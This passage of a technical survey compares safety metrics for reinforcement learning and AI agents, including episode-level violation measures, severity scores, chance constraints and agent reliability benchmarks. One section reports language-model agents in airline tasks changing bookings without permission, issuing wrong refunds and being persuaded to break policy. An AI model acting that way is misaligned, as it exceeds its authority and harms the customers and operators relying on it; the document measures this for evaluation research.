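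Eckel and colleagues' measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest run of unsafe steps in each training episode by the episode's length, so a run of 25 in a 50-step episode gives 0.5. It takes the highest value from each batch of episodes and averages these over part of training. In their experiments, they calculated EMCC for each third of training and included only the worst 10% of batches.

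Dividing by episode length matters when episodes can end early. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic costs than SAC-LB early in training, but its episodes were also much shorter, which left less time for costs to accumulate. TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher EMCC, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB.

EMCC and cost rate rank algorithms quite differently. The table shows results from the hardest version of Circle2D, a small environment that Eckel and colleagues built around the forbidden-zone example. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. SAC-LB penalizes cost more steeply as the cost approaches the limit, and WCSAC constrains the CVaR of cost instead of the average.

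| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, last third of training | Mean cost of finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, but late in training WCSAC's longest violations lasted about 25 steps and CPO's about 10. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely and that cost rate alone gives too simple a picture.

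The table also shows a weakness of EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian has the best score in the last third of training, although it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone. It took about nine unsafe steps in every episode, well over the limit of 5, but scored well because the direct route kept each crossing short. The two algorithms with the longest violations late in training were the only ones whose finished policies stayed within the limit. Eckel and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost.

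Some of their other comparisons are less convincing. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where the Point robot circles inside a permitted region, SAC-Lagrangian had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17), but its EMCC was lower throughout training (0.21 against 0.58 in the last third). Each TRPO-Lagrangian batch contained 20 episodes, while each SAC-Lagrangian batch contained only one. The longest violation in 20 episodes will usually be longer than the longest in one, even if the two policies behave identically, so part of the gap comes from the difference in batch size. The comparison between CPO and WCSAC doesn't have this problem, because CPO had the larger batches and still scored lower. All these results are averages over only three seeds.

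Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the harm, as it did for policies A and B. Eight consecutive steps in a hot or toxic area are probably worse than eight separate steps with time to recover in between. For collisions, the separate steps may be worse because each is a new impact, while eight consecutive steps of contact may be a single impact after which the robot rests against a wall.

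### How severe a violation is

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should keep contact forces below 200 newtons. A 0-or-1 cost treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as an impact of 500. The benchmark scores robots that follow written instructions in simulated kitchens and on tabletops, and it includes limits on how far the robot may push other objects, tilt what it is carrying or strain its joints.

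Duration is a poor measure of severity in these tasks. Excessive forces typically lasted one to four steps of 0.05 seconds each, while objects the robot pushed more than 5 millimeters out of place typically stayed there for more than 40 steps. Counting consecutive unsafe steps would therefore give a slightly displaced salt shaker a far worse score than a violent impact.

Fan and colleagues instead grade each violation by its depth:

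depth = min(1, amount over the threshold / (severe level − threshold))

For contact force, the threshold is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and any contact of 400 or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its most severe violation, and the average over all episodes is the Violation Severity Index.

Two policies can be unsafe equally often but differ in severity. The policies π0.5 and PRTS each stayed within every threshold in 51.2% of 900 kitchen episodes. Their severity scores were 0.195 and 0.241, so the average depth of an unsafe episode was about 0.40 for π0.5 and 0.49 for PRTS.

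Designers have to make more decisions for a graded score than for a count. They must choose a physical quantity, a threshold and a severe level for each kind of violation, then put the different kinds on the same scale. Fan and colleagues set every severe level at twice the threshold, a ratio taken from a technical specification for contact between robots and people, although their simulated scenes contain no people. A score of 1 can mean a 400-newton impact or an object pushed 10 millimeters, and they acknowledge that the two need not be equally harmful. The score also reflects only the worst violation in an episode, so ten hard impacts count the same as one.

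Counts also depend heavily on the thresholds. In the kitchen tasks, the average share of safe episodes was 26% with a force threshold of 100 newtons, 49% with 200 and 77% with 500. The ranking of the policies changed less, but a statement such as "half of all episodes are unsafe" depends heavily on the threshold the designers chose. Severity scores rely more on the realism of the simulator than counts do. The physics engine computes contact forces once per step, which smooths out brief peaks, so it can detect a collision correctly but get its force wrong.

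Grading violations by severity is easier when the constraint concerns a measurable quantity. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) trains with 0-or-1 costs but also reports how far the plant exceeded its limits and for what share of the time. Reporting these separately avoids having to decide how to weigh the size of a violation against its duration. Safety Gym's hazards are only circles marked on the floor, so they have no natural scale of severity. In some CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues use a cost that grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard, and in a task where the robot should stay low, the cost grows with its height. They also use 0-or-1 costs for speeding or leaving a permitted region. The cost limit is 25 in all of these tasks, but in the graded ones it no longer corresponds to 25 unsafe steps.

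Training on more detailed costs is a separate problem from reporting them. *AutoCost* (2023) tested a cost that penalized the agent for every step closer to the nearest hazard, which measures how dangerous the approach is rather than how severe the violation is. Agents trained with CPO on this cost quickly learned to avoid all violations but earned less reward. None of the other hand-designed costs in the paper gave both zero violations and a satisfactory reward. A benchmark could keep the simple cost for training and record severity only for evaluation.

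Some designers leave out severity on purpose. Chemingui and colleagues cap the episodic cost at the limit because they consider the size of any excess secondary. With a limit of 25 in Safety Gym, an episode with 26 unsafe steps then counts the same as one with 500. Capping suits a limit that marks a point of no return, but this limit doesn't obviously mark one.

### The case for using an average

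Average cost is practical to constrain because algorithms can learn to predict it in the same way as expected reward. The expected cost from any point in an episode is the cost of the current step plus the expected cost from the next state onwards, and expected reward has the same structure. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this similarity as one reason the constraint is popular. CVaR is less convenient because whether one more unsafe step puts an episode in the worst 10% depends on how many unsafe steps came before it.

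An average also uses every episode, while an estimate of the tail relies on only a few. According to Hou and colleagues, the noise in the signal for improving a policy's CVaR can grow in inverse proportion to the tail's size, so the signal may be ten times as noisy for the worst 1% of episodes as for the worst 10%. Chemingui and colleagues add that the policy keeps changing during training, so episodes from earlier versions are unreliable evidence of the current version's rare failures.

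Setting a lower limit on the average cost is a crude way to control the tail without estimating it. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian with limits of 10 and 5 and judged the results against the original limit of 25. In single runs, this produced tail-safe policies with substantial returns for both running robots they tried.

The other defense of the CMDP is that it does not have to constrain an average of this kind. Ray and colleagues noted in 2019 that it can be extended to limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, the expected cost in each state, or CVaR. Even an ordinary constraint on expected cost can limit the probability of a violation if the designer changes when the cost occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) assigns a cost of 1 when the agent first becomes unsafe and 0 after that. The expected cost is then the probability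 that an episode contains a violation, which is 1 for policy A and 0.05 for policy B.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar guarantee without stopping the count at the first violation. If δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation and an episode has N steps, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N and each safe step costs −δ/N. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping its expected value at or below zero limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode to δ. The probability of having any unsafe step can't exceed that average, so it is also at most δ.

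This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be far stricter than the requirement. Policy B has a violation in exactly 5% of its episodes, so it meets a requirement of δ = 0.05. But it averages 25 unsafe steps per episode, 500 times what the condition allows.

The CMDP is thus flexible enough to cover most of what an average leaves out. The difficulty of training on the tail is a fair reason to train on the average, but a much weaker reason to report only the average. Even the average is hard to estimate for a policy like B, since 100 test episodes might easily include three bad ones or eight, for a mean of 15 or 40. The tail can be estimated from the same episodes as the mean. Tomilin and colleagues already run each finished policy for 128 episodes, so they could also report the average of the 13 worst.

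## Three meanings of reliability

Tail costs, longest violations and severity scores describe a policy's failures in more detail than an average cost does. Whether any of these figures measures reliability depends on which of three relevant technical meanings the word has. Engineers use it to mean the probability that a system works without failure. Reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean how much an algorithm's results vary and how bad the worst ones are. Some researchers who study AI agents use it for a broader set of properties that includes safety.

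### Operation without failure

In engineering, a reliability figure applies to a stated period and stated conditions. A pump with a reliability of 0.99 over 1,000 hours at a given pressure has a 1% chance of failing within that time. A buyer can infer little from this figure about how the pump would perform over 5,000 hours or at twice the pressure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition presupposes a definition of failure, a usage profile (the demands the system will face and how often it will face each one), and a bounded set of operating conditions. The paper argues that none of these is settled for agents built on language models, which can meet almost any web page, tool or instruction.

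Safety Gym comes closer to meeting these requirements. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, a known random process generates the layouts, and the simulator fixes the physics. An engineer could state a robot's reliability over one episode of the Goal task with little doubt about the period, usage or conditions. But the figure would describe only the robot's performance in the benchmark. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues stressed in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that tests of this kind should represent the demands of actual use, and Safety Gym's random layouts don't represent any particular building.

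What counts as a failure is less clear. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system stops delivering correct service, meaning service that does what the system is for. The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage. If entering a hazard counts as a failure, a robot that takes 20 steps to cross one hazard has failed once, while a robot that spends one step in each of 20 hazards has failed 20 times. Their costs are equal because cost measures the total time in outage, regardless of the number of failures.

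An average cost is closer to what engineers call availability than to reliability. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell measure reliability by the time until a failure, and availability by how correct service alternates with incorrect service. If unsafe steps are the only failures, an average of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 means that the robot is available 97.5% of the time. Policy A, which takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, and policy B, which takes 500 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest, both have this availability. But over one episode, A's reliability is 0 and B's is 0.95. A power supply that cuts out for one second in every forty is also available 97.5% of the time, but it is useless for a job that needs an hour of unbroken power.

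A violation count also leaves out every failure that the cost function doesn't penalize. Correct service includes doing the job, and Avižienis and colleagues list halting as one way to fail. By that standard, the Doggo robots that earned no reward with PPO-Lagrangian were unreliable, regardless of their violation scores. A violation count could cover every failure only for a device whose only function is to prevent violations, such as a speed limiter.

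The benchmark's definition of unsafe behavior can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a system can comply with its written specification and still fail. They call the cause a specification fault. The level 1 Goal task may have one, since it assigns no cost to hitting the vase, and the vase's owner would count a collision as a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability and safety as separate attributes of a broader property, dependability, which also covers availability, integrity (no improper changes to the system) and maintainability. They define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A failure is catastrophic if its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, and minor if the two are of similar size.

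Reliability and safety are separate attributes. A delivery robot that shuts itself down every ten minutes is unreliable but may be safe, while one that runs for a year without a fault and then knocks someone down a staircase has a good record of reliability but isn't safe. They can also conflict, since stopping whenever it detects a person makes a robot safer but less available.

In their earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues describe safety as an extension of reliability. If correct service and all non-catastrophic failures count as one safe state, safety is a measure of the time until the system leaves that state. The calculation is the same as for reliability, except that only catastrophes count as failures. Safety Gym's 0-or-1 cost doesn't supply the data for this calculation, because a catastrophe and a brush against a vase both have a cost of 1.

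Dependability also has a counterpart for each of the two senses of "constraint violation". An unbroken run of unsafe steps corresponds to a single service failure. A limit violation corresponds to what Avižienis and colleagues call a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The cost limit d sets the acceptable amount of unsafe time but ignores severity. Engineers usually give each level of severity its own maximum probability. A CMDP could imitate this with several costs, each with its own limit, but the 2019 experiments used only one cost.

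The cost rate has no direct counterpart among these measures, because a policy in training isn't yet providing a service. The closest engineering idea is reliability growth, in which failures become rarer and engineers use the record of past failures to predict future ones. The cost rate averages over the whole period of improvement.

### Variation and worst cases

Reinforcement learning algorithms can be unreliable in the sense that their results can vary greatly with the random seed, the settings or a detail of the code. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed measures of how performance, usually the return, varies over time within a training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a finished policy.

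In each case they measure both dispersion and risk. Dispersion is how widely the results spread, measured by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). Risk is how bad the worst results are, measured by CVaR. Three cases with two properties each would give six measures, but risk over time has a short-term and a long-term version, so there are seven.

| Variation | Dispersion | Risk |
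|---|---|---|
| Over time, within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations, within a sliding window | Short-term: CVaR of those changes. Long-term: CVaR of the drop below the best performance so far |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range of performance at the same point in training, after smoothing | CVaR of final performance |
| Between episodes of a finished policy | Interquartile range of performance | CVaR of performance |

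Chan and colleagues measure dispersion over time using changes in performance, so that steady improvement does not count as instability. They smooth the training curves before comparing runs, so that brief fluctuations within a run do not look like differences between runs. They include a long-term measure of risk because an algorithm's performance can decline through many small drops as well as one large one.

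All seven measures also work for cost if the direction of risk is reversed, because the worst values are then the highest instead of the lowest. Short-term risk becomes the largest rises in cost from one evaluation to the next, and long-term risk becomes how far the cost climbs above its lowest level so far.

Suppose five training runs finish with average costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 60, and the limit is 25. The median is 24 and the interquartile range is 4 (from 22 to 26), which together suggest that the algorithm dependably settles just under the limit, even though one run is at more than twice the limit. If that run's cost were 600, neither statistic would change. Chan and colleagues chose the interquartile range partly because outliers have little influence on it, and they rely on the risk measures to detect outliers.

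The next table compares these runs with two other sets. With five runs, the CVaR of the worst 20% equals the cost of the worst run.

| Final costs of five runs | Interquartile range | CVaR of worst 20% | Runs within a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 22, 24, 26, 60 | 4 | 60 | 3 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

The algorithm that always finishes at 60 is the most reliable of the three by dispersion alone, and the one that always complies is the least reliable. Low dispersion means only that the next run will probably resemble the previous ones. The risk measure correctly ranks the third algorithm best but doesn't distinguish the first from the second.

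Dispersion can also miss differences between episodes. If policy A has the same cost in every episode and policy B has no cost in 95% of its episodes, both have an interquartile range of 0, and only the risk measure distinguishes them.

Dispersion over time can similarly miss large changes in cost. If the agent whose average cost alternates between 0 and 50 stays at each level for 20 evaluations, 19 in 20 changes between consecutive evaluations are zero. Its dispersion over time is therefore 0, the same as for an agent whose cost stays at 25. Short-term risk does reflect the jumps. It is 25, the average of the worst 5% of changes, half of which are rises of 50 and half of which are zero. Long-term risk is 50 because the agent spends half its time 50 above its lowest cost.

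Long-term risk can be misleading when it is computed from cost instead of return. A large drop from a high return means the agent has lost performance it once had, but a low cost may only mean that the agent hasn't yet learned to move. If its cost then rises from 0 to 20 as it learns the task, the long-term measure records a deterioration of 20, although the agent is within the limit and more useful than before.

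Chan and colleagues divide their measures for finished policies by the median performance, because variation in performance tends to grow with performance. But dividing by median cost makes the safest policies look the most erratic, because their median is close to zero. Policy B's median cost is exactly zero, so the ratio is undefined. Dividing by the cost limit would be more sensible, at least when the limit is above zero.

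Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. They also caution against using confidence intervals to measure dispersion. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an average and shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the spread between runs does not. Tomilin and colleagues narrowed their intervals by using 20 seeds, which made their estimates of each algorithm's average cost more precise. Someone who plans to train one agent and use it also needs to know how far a single run may be from that average.

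Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, apply some of these measures to a count of harmful events. Their agents defend simulated computer networks, and the count is the number of machines an attacker controls at each step. They trained 25 agents for each setup, ran each finished policy for 1,000 episodes, and reported both the average and the extreme 5% of results.

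Bates and colleagues also changed when they count the machines the attacker controls. Simulators for this task normally count them at the end of each step, when the defender may already have recovered a machine that the attacker took earlier in the step. Bates and colleagues also count during the step and use the higher number. In their example, the attacker controls three machines during the step and two at the end, so the usual count would be one too low.

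One of the reward schemes that they tested penalizes the agent only when the attacker controls the entire network. In the simpler of their two simulators, training with this scheme was much steadier over time than training with more detailed rewards, but it produced the agents that lost the most machines. By the measure of dispersion over time, this was a reliable way to train a poor defender. (Part of the difference in steadiness may come from the scale of the rewards, since the detailed schemes subtract a point for every lost machine.)

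A single violation count therefore does not measure reliability in this sense, but counts from several runs or episodes can be used to calculate a measure that does.

### Reliability scores for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues take their definition from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where they find four concerns that recur under different names. They use these as the dimensions of reliability for AI agents:

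- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and whether it takes similar actions and uses similar resources.
- Robustness is whether its success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

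The measures are designed to separate reliability from capability. For each task, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still have a high score. Under the engineering definition, by contrast, a system that never performs its function has a reliability of zero.

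Safety has two parts, which Rabanser and colleagues combine into one score:

compliance = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

harm score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Violations have a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). A task with several violations gets the severity of the worst one. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and breaks a rule in 10 of them, with an average severity of 0.5. Its compliance is 0.90, its harm score is 0.5, and its safety score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. The name "harm score" is a little confusing because a higher score means less harm.

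Compliance is this framework's closest equivalent to a violation count, but it counts tasks instead of steps. It estimates the probability that an episode contains no unsafe step, called the violation-free probability. Subtracting the safety score from 1 gives the average severity of the worst violation in each task, with tasks that have no violations counted as 0. Fan and colleagues calculate their Violation Severity Index, a robotics measure, in the same way.

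The experiments cover 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each model attempted every task five times. Further runs introduced reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats.

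To find violations, Rabanser and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-4o, a list of rules and the record of each run. In the airline tasks, the rules prohibited agents from changing bookings without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, or letting customers persuade them to break the airline's policies. GPT-4o also rated the severity of errors. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can itself be unreliable. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged.

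The newest models broke the airline rules much less often than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, and severe violations were rare but still occurred. Overall reliability, by contrast, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but their scores for the airline tasks look worse. Princeton University's results page, *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists harm scores between 0.25 and 0.50 for 11 agents. The average severity of their violating tasks was therefore between 0.50 and 0.75, or medium to high. For the best agents, this average comes from very few cases. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs, so an agent with 98% compliance had at most about three runs with a violation.

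### Leaving safety out of the total

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and does not include safety. The table compares two models on the airline tasks, using figures from Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*.

| Score | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 |
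| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Harm score | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, broke a rule in 64% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 in 5%, but their overall reliability differs by only 0.11. Two agents on the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both benchmarks, have the same overall reliability of 0.76, though one broke a rule in 16% of tasks and the other in 3%.

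Rabanser and colleagues don't average safety with the other dimensions because violations are rare tail events that an average would hide. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

The worry about averaging is justified. Suppose the agent in their example, which causes a catastrophe in one task out of a hundred, scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, so including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability score from 0.80 to 0.85. Among the real models, GPT-5.2 would rise from 0.81 to 0.85 and Claude 3 Haiku would fall from 0.70 to 0.66.

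Reporting the safety score separately solves only part of the problem, however, because the score is an average. An agent with a high-severity violation in 5% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in 20%. The severity scale stops at 1, so a catastrophe can count for no more than four low-severity violations. This limit is hard to reconcile with the older definition of a catastrophic failure as one whose harm exceeds the benefits of correct service by orders of magnitude. Rabanser and colleagues also report the number of violations at each level of severity for the airline tasks, and these counts are better evidence about rare catastrophes than the safety score.

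The argument applies to robustness as well as safety. Rabanser and colleagues simulate seven kinds of tool failure, the rarest of which makes up 2% of the total. An agent that handled the other six perfectly and always failed on that one would still score high on robustness. If hiding rare failures were a reason to exclude a dimension from reliability, robustness would have to be excluded too.

The argument is an objection to averaging the scores. Other ways of combining them would keep safety in the total without hiding it. The overall score could be the lowest of the four dimension scores, or it could drop to zero whenever compliance falls below a required level. Treating safety as a hard constraint has nearly the same effect as the second option. It also resembles the ranking rule in Safety Gym, which keeps cost separate from return because cost matters so much.

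Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of reliability's four dimensions, although they leave it out of the total. They admit that the total does not give the full picture and plan to look for a sound way to include safety. Its omission is therefore not evidence that violations fall outside reliability.

Their choice of words gives a stronger reason for doubt. They acknowledge that their "reliability" largely overlaps with dependability, minus availability and maintainability, which depend mostly on the computer systems that run the agent. They prefer "reliability" because safety-critical standards use that term for the behavior they study. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, consistency and robustness would belong to reliability, and safety would be a separate attribute. An agent could then be reliable but unsafe if it did the same job equally well every time while breaking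 a rule that the job did not include.

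## From a violation count to a probability of violation-free operation

If any unsafe step makes an episode a failure, the probability of a violation-free episode is the robot's reliability over one episode, leaving aside whether it does its job. Benchmarks mostly report average costs, which only loosely constrain this probability.

### What an average cost guarantees

Let V be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of T steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, the average of V, written E[V], is the average episodic cost. An episode without a violation adds nothing to the total, and an episode with a violation adds at least 1 and at most T. E[V] must therefore lie between P(V ≥ 1) and T × P(V ≥ 1), which gives

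E[V]/T ≤ P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V].

The right-hand side comes from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large, given its average. This bound is informative only when the average is below 1, since no probability can exceed 1.

A policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode has a violation in at least 2.5% of episodes and possibly in all of them, so its probability of completing an episode without a violation can be anything from 0 to 0.975. This probability is 0 for policy A, which takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, and 0.95 for policy B, which takes 500 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest.

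If every step were unsafe with probability 0.025, independently of the others, the violation-free probability would be 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹. Policy B's probability is different because its violations are clustered. The table shows the range for other averages, again with 1,000 steps.

| Average unsafe steps per episode | Lowest possible violation-free probability | If steps are independent | Highest possible |
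|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.99999 |

An average of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode guarantees a violation-free probability of at least 0.99, but the usual cost limit is 25, which is 2,500 times higher. At ordinary limits, the average is more useful for ruling out high reliability than for establishing it. A policy that averages 25 cannot have a violation-free probability of 0.99, however its unsafe steps are spread across episodes.

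The exact probability that an episode contains a violation is E[V] divided by the average number of unsafe steps in episodes with at least one. For policy B this is 25/500 = 0.05. The divisor varies a great deal between policies. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports results for policies trained without a constraint by SAC, the algorithm on which SAC-Lagrangian builds. In the Goal task with the Point robot, only 13% of episodes contained a violation. Yet at a randomly chosen moment, about 100 steps into the episode on average, the policy had taken an average of 4.2 unsafe steps. The episodes with violations must therefore have averaged at least 32 unsafe steps by then (4.2/0.13).

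Other policies spread their violations over more episodes. When Tetteh and Fleming tested SAC-Lagrangian on the level 1 Goal task, its mean cost was 48 and its worst 10% of episodes averaged 116. No episode outside the worst 10% can have had a cost above 116, so a total cost of 4,800 over 100 episodes requires violations in at least 42 of them. If each training run resembled the average, the policy was violation-free in at most 58% of episodes.

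These bounds are needed only when a paper publishes summary figures without the individual episode costs. Anyone who has those costs can count how many are zero.

### Constraining the probability itself

A designer who cares about violation-free episodes can make them the constraint:

P(no unsafe step in the episode) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. This is a chance constraint. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it for safety-critical uses and describes the usual limit on cumulative cost as "a more lenient form". Which constraint is more lenient depends on the cost limit, however. A limit of 25 permits a violation in every episode, but a limit of 0.01 is stricter than a chance constraint with δ = 0.01.

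The term "probabilistic constraint" can also mean something weaker. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for a limit on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 25, a robot that takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode satisfies this constraint. The two meanings coincide when the threshold is zero because, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, an episode's total cost is zero exactly when none of its states violates the requirement.

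Chance constraints are harder to train on than average costs because an episode's safety is a single yes-or-no outcome that depends on every step. According to *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), there was no ready formula for how the probability of a safe episode changes with the policy, and some earlier work used a lower bound instead.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 paper on humanoid and aerial robots, gives a formula that applies to any bounded score for a whole episode, including this yes-or-no score. In its experiments, though, constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. If nearly every early episode contains a violation, nearly every episode gets the same score, and the agent can't learn from the scores which actions made things worse.

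The robots therefore trained on the modified cost described earlier, which gives each safe step a small credit and limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode to δ. Meeting this limit guarantees that the chance constraint holds, but the limit is much stricter than the constraint itself. With δ = 0.05, the drone was allowed an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per ten-second episode of 1,000 decisions, compared with 25 in the usual Safety Gym setup.

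In practice the training differed from this scheme in two ways. Safe steps earned less credit near the boundary of the safe region, which encouraged the robots to keep their distance and leaves the guarantee intact. Later steps also counted for less than earlier ones, which weakens the guarantee by an amount the paper gives a formula for. For the humanoid, which made 500 decisions per episode with δ = 0.1, a discount of 0.999 per step would raise the guaranteed maximum probability of a violation from 10% to about 13%. With a discount of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the formula gives a maximum of about 300%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

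The results are better than the guarantee. The paper plots the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is the quantity a chance constraint limits. In a squatting task where the humanoid had to keep its body at least 0.4 meters high, the new method had fewer violations than CPO and performed the task better. It also had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar performance. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as the new method only when the penalty weight was well chosen. The trained policies ran on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training.

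Milosevic and colleagues' February 2026 paper takes a different approach, based on survival. At each step with cost c, the agent "survives" with probability e^(−λc), where λ sets how severe a violation is. A safe step leaves survival unchanged. With λ = 0.9, the final value in their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, a step with a cost of 1 multiplies it by 0.41. The constraint requires a minimum probability of surviving to a randomly chosen moment, which comes about 100 steps into the episode on average. If G is the number of unsafe steps up to that moment, then

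survival probability = E[e^(−λG)].

For very large λ, this is the probability of reaching the random moment without a violation. With λ = 0.9, an episode with one unsafe step counts as 41% survived, and one with five counts as 1%. Survival is therefore a softened version of the probability of operating without a violation, over a period usually much shorter than the full 1,000 steps. Survival is only calculated, and the simulated robot keeps running after it "dies".

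Survival is almost unaffected by what happens after the first few unsafe steps. If two policies each have a violation in 5% of episodes, and the violations last 10 steps for one and 500 for the other, their survival probabilities can both be about 0.95. Milosevic and colleagues prove that survival can stay fixed while average cost grows without limit. The two measures determine each other in the special case where G follows an exponential distribution, which requires nearly every episode to contain a violation by the random moment. In the fitted curves, this share is about 80% for the HalfCheetah robot's running task and 4% for the Point robot's Goal task, so the correspondence does not hold where violations are concentrated in a few episodes.

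Two survival-based algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, were tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. The tests added a fixed bonus to the reward at each step the agent survived, rather than requiring a particular survival probability. The table gives average costs after a million training steps, with the minimum violation-free probability that each average guarantees by Markov's inequality.

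| Task | AS-SAC cost | Guaranteed violation-free probability | VT-MPO cost | Guaranteed violation-free probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.0 | about 0.95 or more | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Ant | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Hopper | 3.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| RacecarCircle | 22.6 | 0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| PointPush | 80.7 | 0 | 13.4 | 0 |
| PointGoal | 57.6 | 0 | 59.6 | 0 |
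| CarButton | 311 | 0 | 303 | 0 |

Eleven of the 16 results are within the benchmark's limit of 25, but only five are low enough to guarantee that any episodes are violation-free, and all five come from running tasks. Even these guarantees apply only to typical training runs, because the costs appear to be interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the values. With three million steps, AS-SAC reduced its cost on PointGoal to 23.3, which meets the limit but is compatible with a violation in every episode.

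### Safe episodes and successful training

In many papers, safety "with high probability" does not mean a high probability that an episode is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for robots whose physics is only partly known. The algorithm samples many possible models of the physics and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within a tightened limit in every model. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth. The algorithm must also start with a policy that is safe under all the physics considered possible.

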